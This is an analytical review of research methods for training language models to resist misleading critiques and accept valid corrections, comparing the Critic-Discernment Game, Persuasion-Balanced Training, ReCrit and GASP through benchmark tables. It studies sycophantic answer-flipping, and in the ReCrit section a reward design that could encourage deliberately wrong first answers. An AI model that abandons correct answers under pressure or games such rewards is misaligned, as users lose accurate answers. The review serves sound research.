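| Step judging, MATH500 (F1) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 68.9 |
| Change after rechecking, GSM8K | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
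| Change after rechecking, MATH500 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Long reasoning | 25.3 | 22.8 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 28.3 | 29.4 |

The critics added almost nothing on plain mathematics. Expert Iteration solved about five more GSM8K problems than the full game and about five fewer MATH500 problems. Wang and colleagues argue that the game improves on ordinary self-training, because Meta had already trained this Llama on selected solutions it had generated itself. But two more rounds of such training raised its scores by 1.9 and 1.4 points, so the model could evidently still gain from that method.

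The game has a clearer lead in judging steps and rechecking, though Expert Iteration accounts for three of the seven points that the game added to F1 on MATH500, and for 0.9 of the 2.2 points that the game added to rechecking on GSM8K. Step-DPO matched the game at solving MATH500 problems but left the model worse than before at judging steps and rechecking, so learning to write better steps did not teach this model to recognise bad ones.

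The game's widest lead over Expert Iteration is on long reasoning, where it scored 29.7% against 22.8%. This accounts for almost half of its lead when the seven scores are averaged. But the gap may have little to do with telling good critiques from bad. Expert Iteration trains the model on direct solutions, which may discourage a long, self-questioning style. Two-thirds of the solver's examples in the game are replies that reconsider an earlier solution, which is closer to that style. A version trained with only a helpful critic, without misleading critiques, scored 29.4%, almost as much as the full game.

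### Removing one critic

Each single-critic version scored below the full game on all seven measures. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two critics work better together. But many of the differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. The paper also does not say whether the single-critic solvers received extra examples to replace the missing ones, so less training data could explain part of the difference.

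The misleading critic seems to matter most for keeping right answers. Without it, rechecking results were 1.9 points worse on both tests, and the solver got about 25 fewer GSM8K problems right at the first attempt. Removing the helpful critic hurt rechecking on MATH500 the most, turning a 1.4-point gain into a 3.0-point loss. Judging steps depended much less on having both critics, since either one alone gave about two-thirds or more of the full game's improvement on MATH500.

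Wang and colleagues write that both single-critic versions became worse at self-correction than the original Llama. This is true on MATH500, where the original gained 1.0 points and the two versions lost 3.0 and 0.5, but not on GSM8K, where the original lost 1.5 points and the two versions lost 0.5 and 1.2. Averaged across the two tests, the original did better than both.

They suggest that a solver trained with only one critic may come to rely on it too much or to ignore it. Over-reliance fits the solver trained only with helpful critics, which revises too readily. Ignoring the critic is a poor explanation for the solver trained only against misleading critiques, which lost 3.0 points on MATH500. A solver that ignored every request to reconsider would keep all its answers, so its accuracy would not change. This solver must have abandoned right answers, even though it had been trained to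 keep them.

Separate repair and flip rates for the two versions would help explain this, but the paper gives only the net changes. A more direct test would give each single-critic solver critiques from both kinds of critic. If the explanation is right, the solver trained with a helpful critic should accept misleading critiques, and the solver trained with a misleading critic should reject valid ones. The rechecking test cannot test this explanation because it includes no critiques.

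### Matches between rounds

Wang and colleagues paired solvers from different stages of training with helpful and misleading critics from different stages, on problems from the test set. These matches come closest to measuring the skill that the game is supposed to teach. With helpful critics, both sides improved with training, and the final solver and final critic corrected the most mistakes. With misleading critics, the second-round solver did best against the first-round critic, and the first-round solver did worst against the second-round critic, so both players had learned something about beating the other.

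The researchers write that the second-round solver can easily resist a misleading critic that has had too little training, and they report that the solver's win rate rises from 24.0% to 56.3%. "Easily" seems generous, since the solver still fails in more than four matches out of ten against a critic the researchers consider weak, even though the solver's prompt warns that the critique may be misleading.

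If every failure meant that the model abandoned a correct answer, the flip rate would be about 44%. At that rate, criticizing every answer could raise accuracy only for a solver that started below about 70%, even if it corrected all its mistakes. The main Llama model starts at 86.8% on GSM8K. The real flip rate may be lower, though, if the researchers counted a win only when the reply contained the fixed rejection sentence, as they did when choosing training examples.

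The paper also says the mathematics scores rose mainly in the second round because the early critic was weak and the later attacks were stronger. The results for the two Llama models fit this explanation, but Qwen's best single-answer scores came after the first round.

Several other things also changed between the rounds. The second-round solver trained on examples from both rounds, with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) and batches of 256 examples instead of 32. Its helpful critic had also improved. Isolating the effect of stronger attacks would require rerunning the second round with the misleading critic left untrained and everything else the same. The paper reports no such run and instead supports the explanation by examining individual episodes.

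### Conditions the experiments left out

The test problems were new to the solver, but they came from the same two benchmarks as the training problems. All have a final answer that a program can check. The experiments included no science, law, medicine or programming, and no question on which a critique might be partly right. The researchers did not check whether the training harmed the model's abilities outside mathematics. None of the experiments tested real-world decision-making, although Wang and colleagues, in their summary for general readers on the conference website, call the game a step towards systems that are more robust in it.

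The critics varied even less than the problems. In the main experiment, they were all copies of one Llama model with the same prompt. The solver never faced a critic from another model family, a much stronger model or a person. It also never faced a challenge that gave no reasons, such as "I don't think so, are you sure?" Laban and colleagues tested challenges of this kind and found that a small change in wording could triple the loss of accuracy. A solver trained against one narrow style of critique could do well in the matches and still give in to such challenges.

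Each exchange also ended after one critique and one reply, so the solver never faced a critic that, over several turns, repeated its objection, changed its argument or claimed authority. It is unclear how much of the solver's resistance would remain without the warning in its prompt.

The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Only the instruction-trained Llama was given all four kinds of test, while the other two models were tested only on mathematics. Qwen's results were uneven, so the benefit may not carry over to other models, especially ones many times larger.

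No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Wang and colleagues have released their code, and some of the missing tests would need no new training. For example, one could test the finished solver on critiques written by a different model and leave the warning out of its prompt.

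## Persuasion-Balanced Training: learning from dialogues that go both ways

The single-critic versions of the Critic-Discernment Game give only weak evidence that a solver needs practice with both helpful and misleading critics. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had already made the comparison more directly in work posted in October 2024 and presented in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained some models only to resist persuasion, some only to accept it, and some to do both, which they called Persuasion-Balanced Training. They then tested every model in both directions and found that each kind of one-sided training overcorrected.

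### From a discussion to a preference pair

The training data come from discussions between pairs of small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The researchers used these discussions to train small models and also Llama-3.1-70B, which is roughly ten times larger. The procedure has five steps:

1. Two models receive a trivia question with a known answer, and they take turns replying to each other.
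2. At each turn, the researchers sample several alternative replies instead of one. The discussion continues separately from each, so it branches into a tree.
3. A program compares the answer in every reply with the known one and gives the reply a score.
4. Two alternative replies to the same message form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring reply as the better one.
5. The researchers balance the pairs, so that the model sees as many examples of rightly resisting its partner as of rightly accepting what its partner says.

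The score looks ahead. Write c(n) = 1 if reply n gives the right answer and c(n) = 0 if it does not. The score of reply n is then

S(n) = c(n) + Σ S(m), summed over every direct reply m to n

Each S(m) includes the scores of the replies to m, so a reply's score is its own correctness plus the correctness of every reply that follows it in the tree.

Suppose the question is which moon is the largest in the solar system. Model A answers Ganymede, which is right, and model B answers Titan. The researchers sample three replies from A, then two replies from B to each. B's replies end the dialogue, so each scores 1 if it answers Ganymede and 0 if it answers Titan.

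| A's reply | A's own answer | B's two replies | Score of A's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Ganymede and gives the diameters of both moons | 1 | Ganymede, Ganymede | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Keeps Ganymede without a reason | 1 | Ganymede, Titan | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Switches to Titan | 0 | Titan, Titan | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

(Counting a wrong answer as −1 would give the same ranking here, because the three branches are the same size.)

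The researchers can use this small tree to teach the model both to resist persuasion and to accept it. To teach resistance, they pair a reply in which A keeps "Ganymede" with the one in which A gives in. B's two replies to the unexplained "Ganymede" also form a pair. B started out wrong, so the better reply is the one that accepts A's answer.

Two of A's replies are right, but the one with the diameters scores higher because it convinced B both times. The scoring therefore also favours arguments that persuade the other model of the right answer. But on score alone, a wrong reply can be the better example. Suppose A keeps Ganymede in one reply and B then says Titan twice, while in another reply A switches to Titan and B then says Ganymede twice. The right reply scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2.

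As in the Critic-Discernment Game, a poor argument for the right answer gets full credit. Unlike that game, Persuasion-Balanced Training doesn't reward either model for misleading the other, and the researchers collect the discussions before training starts. The pressure on the model therefore doesn't increase as it improves.

### One-sided and balanced training compared

One test measured how often a model adopts a false answer after someone argues for it. Without persuasion training, Llama-3.1-70B did so 60.8% of the time. Resist-only training did best on this measure, cutting the rate to 15.1%. Balanced training cut it to 22.7%, while accept-only training raised it to 85.8%.

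Resist-only training lowered the model's accuracy even before anyone applied pressure. The untrained model got 73.1% of trivia questions right at the first attempt, and the resist-only model got 43.9%. The resist-only figure varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed, so a few badly damaged runs may account for much of the drop. Even so, a method that sometimes ruins a model's first answers is hard to recommend, and adopting few falsehoods is less of an achievement when the model gets most questions wrong on its own.

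The researchers also challenged the model with "I don't think so, are you sure?", a prompt from the FlipFlop experiment. This cut the untrained model's accuracy to 40.1%. After balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. That is a large improvement, but Laban and colleagues noted that a model that never changed its answers would also pass this test.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a test set to tell good judgement from stubbornness. The model should keep its own answer in some cases and accept the other answer in others. Models trained only to resist or only to accept did poorly on the cases that called for the opposite, and the balanced models had the best overall results. Together with the misinformation test, these results are the main evidence that resisting and accepting have to be trained together, at least with this method.

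Neither the misinformation test nor the "are you sure" challenge closely resembles the training discussions, so the gains carried over to other kinds of pressure.

### Discussions between a stronger and a weaker model

When two models discuss a question and must agree on an answer, each has to give way at the right times. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker ones and found that, without balanced training, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. The pair did about as well as the stronger model in one order but only about as well as the weaker model in the other. With balanced training, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2% and the order mattered less, because the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's performance.

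The 2.5-point gain is modest, and the steadier results probably matter more in practice. Someone setting up such a discussion often won't know which model is right about a given question, so they can't choose the better order in advance.

The training questions were all trivia, but balanced training also helped when the researchers tested the pairs on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning. The benefit transferred to a new subject, but the situation was similar. The partner was still a language model, the discussion had the same form, and the questions had short answers that a program can check.

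### Switching to the more plausible answer

What does a balanced model go by when it decides whether to switch? Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared how plausible a model found its own answer and its partner's, using the probabilities that the model assigned to them, and fitted a regression to predict whether it would switch. They concluded that a model is more likely to switch when the other answer is more plausible, relative to its own. (The signs of the coefficients in their published table appear to be reversed, since they imply the opposite of what the text describes.)

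This way of deciding is reasonable if the model is good at judging which answers are plausible. If it has learned enough astronomy to find Ganymede much more likely than Titan, it will keep Ganymede when challenged, and will accept Ganymede if it first said Titan by mistake. But it could do both without understanding the argument. An argument might still affect the decision by making one of the answers seem more plausible, but the model could reject a bad argument without finding its flaw.

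Judging answers by plausibility fails when the false answer is the more plausible one. The model will then give up a right answer for a popular misconception, and will refuse a valid correction that sounds unlikely. The TruthfulQA benchmark consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Balanced training protected models against ordinary falsehoods, but on TruthfulQA it made both of the small models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested adopt more misinformation than before.

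Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) made believable falsehoods the standard case in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, which explicitly builds on Persuasion-Balanced Training. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (professional and academic subjects) and SALAD-Bench (safety). For each question, GPT-4o-mini picked the most plausible wrong option. If the solver's first answer was right, it then received three messages in favour of this wrong option; otherwise, it received three in favour of the right one. The messages stated what "the correct answer" was and usually added an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion.

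The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, either on resisting examples alone or on both kinds. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the preferred replies, which refuted the false messages and agreed with the true ones. The table shows the repair rate r and the flip rate f after three messages. The last column uses those rates in the accuracy formula from the start of this report to calculate the share of all questions that the solver would end up answering correctly.

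| Test | Training | First answer right (%) | Repair rate (%) | Flip rate (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 37.4 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 63.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only | 36.5 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 43.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Balanced | 37.5 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| SALAD-Bench | None | 72.0 | 71.7 | 94.2 | 24.3 |
| SALAD-Bench | Resist only | 90.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 89.6 |
| SALAD-Bench | Balanced | 89.0 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 84.3 |

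On MMLU-Pro, the untrained model accepted nearly everything, whether true or false, so its repair rate of 98.7% is almost no evidence of good judgement. The repair rate was only 2 points higher than the rate at which the model gave up right answers. Balanced training widened this gap to 16 points, but the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers. On SALAD-Bench the gap was 56 points. The difference between the tests fits the plausibility account, since an 8-billion-parameter model that gets only 37% of MMLU-Pro questions right has little knowledge to help it reject a well-chosen wrong option. But Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the safety questions differ in other ways too.

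After resist-only training, the model almost never accepted corrections on SALAD-Bench, yet it had the highest final accuracy there. This is the base-rate effect again, since 90% of its first answers were right. On such questions, the case for balanced training depends on how much the remaining 10% matter or whether the solver will face harder questions later, rather than on average accuracy.

Resist-only training also left the first answers on MMLU-Pro almost unchanged, so training a model to resist does not inevitably cause the collapse to 43.9% seen in the earlier experiment. Tan and colleagues included examples that rewarded a right first answer, which may have prevented a similar collapse. Their test questions were new to the model, but the types of appeal were the same as in training.

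### How general the cost of one-sided training is

Other researchers have found the same overcorrection with other methods. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a hesitant user suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned to disagree with users' false claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the suggestions, depending on the model. The paper gives no figure for the models before training, but the same models accepted 60.9% to 75.2% when simply told to think step by step.

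They also tested a method of their own, SMART, which searches many possible lines of reasoning and rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the right answer. Its training situations all involve a user who is wrong or a challenge to a right answer, so in that sense the training is one-sided. Yet the SMART models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid suggestions, and were also much better at resisting false ones. Models trained with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, accepted 35.9% to 50.2% of valid suggestions. Practice in resisting seems to harm acceptance of valid suggestions less when the model learns to work out the answer than when it learns that users who object are usually wrong.

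Training on balanced examples doesn't guarantee a balanced model either. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on examples of resisting false pressure, examples of accepting valid corrections, or both, and tested them on four datasets. The false pressure came from a user who suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?", while the valid correction was a reference note with supporting evidence. Resist-only training on a fact-checking dataset reduced how often one Llama model gave in to false pressure by 32.9 points, but also reduced how often it accepted valid corrections by about 50 points. Training on both kinds of example reduced this trade-off, but in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still didn't improve together.

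That result is disappointing because the task was in one respect easier than telling good arguments from bad. A reference note came with every valid correction but never with the false pressure, so a model could have told them apart by their format. Qwen3-8B did worst. It gave up only 17.1% of its right answers before training, and resist-only training made it give up more on all four datasets. A method that helps a very easily swayed model may not help one that already resists well, and may even harm it.

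Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by ranking individual neurons by how much they contributed to giving in under pressure and, separately, to accepting evidence. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same in both rankings. This overlap may help explain why training that targets one behaviour also changes the other.

The same link appears in much more capable models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares how often a model adopts a claim from the user with how often it adopts the same claim from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claims 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted only 27% of the claims from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5,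 and was reluctant to adopt even claims that would have corrected its mistakes. System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user lowered both rates, even though they did not mention other sources.

These experiments also show that a claim's source matters, not only its plausibility. Models adopted the same claim more often when the researchers raised the source's stated track record. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should count as warranted if the evidence available at the time supported it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. Persuasion-Balanced Training uses the opposite standard, so its scoring favours a reply that ignores a partner's strong but misleading evidence. This encourages the model to rely on what it already believes, which may be unwise when its partner knows more.

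### The effect of short replies

Another reason to be careful with the early results is that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues limited most replies to 80 tokens, or about sixty words, which leaves little room to check an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested such limits on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, challenging their answers without giving reasons. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%. After the challenge, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the shorter limit, which is within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 points with the longer one.

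Lee then looked at the models' internal states just after the challenge, before they replied. He trained a simple classifier on these states to predict which wrong answers a model would change, and applied it to the right answers. When replies were short, but not when they were long, the classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for its confidence. So when a model has no room to reason, a single tendency to change its answer seems to govern both behaviours. Training that weakens this tendency would be expected to make the model correct fewer wrong answers as well as abandon fewer right ones.

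Some of the harm from resist-only training could therefore come from the short replies rather than the one-sided examples. SMART's results also suggest this, since it trains the model's reasoning and preserves most of the model's willingness to accept corrections. But Lee did not train any models to resist or accept, and the link between the two behaviours in Shapira and colleagues' experiments held even for frontier models. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the resist-only, accept-only and balanced training with room for full replies.

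## ReCrit: rewarding the change between the first and the second answer

Persuasion-Balanced Training scores a reply without regard to what the model said before. ReCrit, which Xu and colleagues released in May 2026, bases its reward on how a solver's answer after criticism differs from its answer before. The critic is a set of stock lines, so it isn't trained, unlike the misleading critic in the Critic-Discernment Game.

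### Four outcomes and two ways to reward them

One of the examples that Xu and colleagues publish asks how many peaks appear in the carbon-13 NMR spectrum of a molecule called cubane-1,3-dicarboxylic acid. The right answer is 5, but a solver that overestimates the molecule's symmetry may say 3. Suppose the solver attempts the question four times, and each time a critic asks it to check its work. An ordinary final-answer reward pays 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. ReCrit distinguishes four outcomes:

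| First answer | Second answer | Outcome | Final-answer reward | Compared with group average | ReCrit reward | Compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Repaired | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.875 |
| 5 | 5 | Kept right | 1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.475 |
| 5 | 3 | Flipped | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.125 |
| 3 | 3 | Still wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.225 |

The final-answer reward is the same for the first two attempts, although only one of them involved a useful revision. It is also the same for the last two, although the solver abandoned a right answer in one and never had one in the other. ReCrit trains with a form of GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Under ReCrit's reward, the attempt that abandoned a right answer falls five times as far below that average as the attempt that was wrong both times.

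A final-answer reward still encourages the solver to respond well to criticism. It rewards keeping a right first answer and correcting a wrong one, so it ranks the solver's options in the same order as ReCrit does. But the solver can get this reward without learning to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to review their own answers. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught the models to improve the first answer and then leave it unchanged, which can be rewarded as much on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

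An earlier method, SCoRe, also rewarded the change between two answers. It adds a bonus when the second answer corrects the first, subtracts the same amount when a correct answer becomes wrong, and adds nothing when correctness stays the same. On 500 held-out mathematics problems, SCoRe cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's flip rate from 30.0% to 2.3% and raised its repair rate from 9.7% to 14.5%. Second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than first answers with the bonus, and 2.6 points more accurate without it. Much of the benefit therefore came from the rest of the training, including a first stage that improved the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's.

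ReCrit has another advantage over a final-answer reward. If all four attempts at a question end with the right answer, the final-answer reward scores them all the same, so GRPO has nothing to compare. ReCrit still scores repairs differently from answers that were right from the start. Xu and colleagues found that rewards varied more within groups under ReCrit. Some of the extra variation comes from the wider scale, since ReCrit's best and worst rewards are two points apart instead of one.

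### What the weights encourage

After a right first answer, ReCrit pays 1.6 points more for keeping it than for flipping it. After a wrong one, it pays 1.1 points more for a repair than for staying wrong. With a final-answer reward, both differences are 1. Suppose a solver thinks its answer is right with probability p, and knows which other answer must be right if it isn't. Keeping and switching then earn the same on average when

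0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) = (1 − p) − p

which gives p ≈ 0.41. With a final-answer reward, the solver should switch as soon as p falls below 0.5. On paper, then, ReCrit's weights make a solver slightly more attached to its first answer.

GRPO complicates this because it compares attempts that began with different first answers. If two attempts repair a wrong answer and two keep a right one, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the average is 0.8. Training then makes the two below-average replies less likely, even though keeping a right answer is the desired behavior. A final-answer reward would be the same for all four, so training would not make any of them more or less likely. Xu and colleagues do not report how often such groups occur.

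Rewarding the solver more for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one could also teach it to get its first answer wrong. The bonus in the Critic-Discernment Game has the opposite effect, since it rewards a right first answer. *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a related problem. If the reward for a successful second attempt applies to everything the model wrote, training also reinforces the wrong first answer. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by concentrating the training on the second answer. Average first-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points in their smaller model and rose by 1.3 in the larger one, so there is little sign that the solver learned to get its first answer wrong.

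### Criticism without evidence

After each first answer, the training program randomly picks a stock line that is opposing (a challenge to the answer), neutral (a request to verify it) or supportive (agreement with it). The choice does not depend on the answer, so the line is no evidence of whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues mix the three attitudes because a solver trained only on opposing lines might learn to change its answer whenever it was challenged, and one trained only on supportive lines might learn never to change it. With the mixture, the solver has to look at the question again to decide whether to change its answer.

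The three complete exchanges in the paper's appendix all use the same neutral line: "Can you verify your reasoning? I want to make sure nothing was overlooked." In all three, the solver corrects a wrong answer, but its reasons can be weak. One question concerns a method for calculating how much sunlight water vapour absorbs. In its first reply, the solver rejects an option about precomputed tables because the method doesn't need them. In its second, it chooses that option because tables are fast, without addressing its earlier objection. ReCrit would give this change the full +1.0 reward, because the reward depends only on the two answers.

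Another recent experiment suggests that challenges without content can teach only part of the skill. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also penalise both abandoning a right answer and refusing a valid challenge. In their method, the model writes an argument against its own answer, judges that argument and then answers again. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised its accuracy after a challenge by an average of 5.9 points across nine benchmarks. When they replaced the argument with a challenge that did not depend on the model's answer, the gain was 2.7 points.

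Abbasloo and Cheng also trained a version that reviewed its answer without any opposition. They rewarded it for a right second answer and penalised it for abandoning a right first one, a scheme similar to ReCrit's. When challenged, it gave up right answers on 15.0% of all test items, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 1.0% for the full method. The reward did not help the model resist challenges when its training had included none. ReCrit's training does at least expose the solver to opposition.

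GPT-5.4 wrote the training questions from passages in scientific papers, and Gemini-3.1-Pro discarded those it found ambiguous or wrong. In Xu and colleagues' published code, a separate judge model grades both of the solver's answers against the known one.

To save time, the program stops waiting once 75% of a batch has finished its second answers, and treats the rest as if the solver had kept its first answer. The unfinished replies are probably the longest, so stopping early may discard some of the most thorough rechecking. Waiting for every reply raised the larger model's average accuracy from 55.59% to 56.42%, while stopping at 60% lowered it to 53.59%.

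### Results on three science benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in chemistry (ChemBench), biomedicine (TRQA) and earth science (EarthSE). They compared ReCrit with four other kinds of training:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on science questions and answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO)
- GRPO with a final-answer reward
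- Critique-GRPO, which adds written critiques and the revisions they prompt

The table shows accuracy after criticism, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training | 4B model (%) | 9B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.15 | 45.40 |
| SFT | 39.09 | 47.09 |
| DPO | 40.36 | 47.59 |
| GRPO | 40.54 | 47.41 |
| Critique-GRPO | 41.71 | 48.93 |
| ReCrit | 51.49 | 55.59 |

ReCrit's large lead comes almost entirely from the second answer. On ChemBench, for example, the 4B model trained with GRPO scored 56.0% on its first answer and 54.5% after criticism, while the ReCrit model rose from 50.5% to 61.0%.

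To see what changed, one has to convert the published figures. Xu and colleagues give repairs and flips as shares of all questions. (Their introduction describes Qwen3-max's 6.98% on TRQA as a share of its right answers, but their results table defines it as a share of all questions.) The conversion used earlier for Qwen3-max gives these rates:

| Model | Benchmark | Repair rate, untrained (%) | Repair rate, ReCrit (%) | Flip rate, untrained (%) | Flip rate, ReCrit (%) |
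|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | ChemBench | 2.2 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| 4B | TRQA | 0.0 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 |
| 4B | EarthSE | 0.0 | 37.3 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| 9B | ChemBench | 7.4 | 32.5 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 9B | TRQA | 2.6 | 21.4 | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| 9B | EarthSE | 6.5 | 25.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The flip rate rose in every row. On ChemBench's 200 questions, the untrained 4B model repaired two answers (1.0%) and flipped three (1.5%), while the ReCrit model repaired 33 (16.5%) and flipped 12 (6.0%). The net gain came from more revising, and the complete system was worse at keeping right answers than the untrained model.

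Xu and colleagues present ReCrit as a remedy for models that abandon right answers under criticism, but these untrained models rarely changed any answer, right or wrong. The main problem in this test was closer to the one Jiang and colleagues measured, where models fail to correct their mistakes.

More revising helped because the questions were hard. On TRQA, the trained 4B model flipped right answers at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. It still gained 11 points because about three-quarters of its first answers were wrong. Its revisions were better than chance, since a solver switching at random among four options would flip right answers at three times the rate it corrected wrong ones. But by the break-even condition, the 4B model's rates on TRQA would lower accuracy on any set of questions where the solver's initial accuracy is above about 46%. The highest such threshold in the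 table is about 82%, for the 9B model on ChemBench.

Untrained models can revise this much under other conditions. With room for a long reply, the untrained Qwen3-8B in Lee's experiment repaired 43.1% of its wrong answers and changed 12.6% of its right ones. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and challenges all differ, but it suggests that ReCrit may partly teach a model to use an ability it already has, by working through the question again instead of repeating its answer.

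### Where the extra flips came from

After the solver gives its second answer, the complete ReCrit system passes the question and the candidate answers to another model of the same size, which reasons briefly and gives the final answer. Xu and colleagues say this model's purpose is to put answers into a consistent form for scoring. They also tested the 9B system at several stages of assembly, so we can separate this model's effect from that of the training. Each row below adds one component to the previous row, and the figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

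| Version of the 9B system | Repaired (% of questions) | Flipped (% of questions) | Accuracy after criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| Adjusted weights for the outcomes | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Answer-finalising model | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

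The final-answer reward increased repairs and flips by almost the same amount, so they cancelled out, as Xu and colleagues had argued would happen. The reward based on four outcomes then nearly doubled the repairs, and the adjusted weights mostly reduced the flips. By the fifth row, repairs had risen from 2.78% to 8.11% and flips had fallen from 2.68% to 1.68%, both of which were aims of the training. The evidence for greater resistance is thin, however, because the one-point drop in flips is only about six of the roughly 620 questions in the three tests, and the paper gives no margins of error.

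The answer-finalising model then raised flips to 4.58%, well above their starting level, and added more repairs than all of the training had. A model that only tidied up the format should not turn right answers into wrong ones. The finalising model must therefore have been replacing some of the solver's answers with its own. This is unsurprising, since it is given the question, reasons about it and was trained on examples from the same subjects.

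The extra model helped overall on these benchmarks, adding 5.4 points of repairs and 2.9 points of flips. Repairs rose from 15.2% to 25.4% of wrong first answers, and flips rose from 3.6% to 9.8% of right ones. If those rates stayed the same on easier questions, the extra model would help only where less than about 62% of the solver's first answers were right, and it would be better to leave it out above that level.

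It also makes the comparison with other methods less even, because Xu and colleagues list no such model in those methods' settings. Without it, ReCrit's lead over Critique-GRPO at 9B shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.1. They did not publish the same breakdown for the 4B model, so it is unclear how much of that model's larger rise in flips came from training.

### The penalty for staying wrong

The smallest weight, −0.1 for an answer that stays wrong, has no direct effect on accuracy, but it affects how hard the solver tries to find a better answer. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0 to 0.1, repairs increased from 3.48% to 5.09% of questions. When they raised it further, to 0.4, repairs dropped sharply and flips increased. (These repair figures are lower than those of the ReCrit versions in the table above, so the two experiments are probably not directly comparable.)

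ReCrit explains that a solver under a heavy penalty overreacts to criticism and starts changing answers without good reason. The weights alone would not justify this. Even with a penalty of 0.4, a repair earns 1.4 points more than staying wrong, while keeping a right answer earns 1.6 points more than flipping it, so a solver that judged its own answers well would still keep any answer it thought more likely right than wrong. The overreaction is easier to understand in a solver that judges poorly. On questions beyond its ability, such a solver has few repairs to learn from, so a strong penalty may teach it to avoid its first answer without teaching it which answer to prefer.

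### What the tests held out

The benchmark questions were new to the solver, though the training questions covered the same three sciences. Xu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, with one criticism and one reply. They note that open-ended tasks would need better judges and longer exchanges would need new rules for combining rewards. Both models belong to the same family and have at most 9 billion parameters each.

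The more important omission is that the solver never faced criticism with content, in training or in the tests. No critic pointed to a real mistake or argued for one that didn't exist. The published flip rates also combine the three kinds of stock line. Flips after an opposing line would measure resistance to pressure, while flips after a neutral request to verify would show that the solver abandons right answers even without opposition.

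## Guided Adversarial Self-Play: recovering from errors planted in the reasoning

Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP), released in February 2026, plants errors in the solver's unfinished reasoning, while the methods described so far challenge its finished answer. One model plays both roles. As the *polluter*, it rewrites a short passage of a correct solution to introduce a mistake. As the solver, it has to continue from the altered text and still reach the right answer. Nothing in the solver's prompt indicates that the text was altered, whereas the solver in the Critic-Discernment Game was warned that a critique might be misleading.

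### One episode

1. GASP's developers take 7,500 problems from the MATH training set and keep those that the original model solves four times out of four.
2. The solver writes a correct solution, and a program cuts it off at 0, 25, 50 or 75% of its length.
3. The polluter sees the problem, the text before the cut and the next passage, which is about 10% of the solution. It rewrites that passage.
4. The solver continues from the rewritten passage, in 64 separate attempts.
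5. A program compares each final answer with the known one.

The polluter is prompted to edit the passage lightly and keep its style. It must make at least one mathematical statement false, preferably by changing an existing number. It may not give a final answer or hint that anything is wrong.

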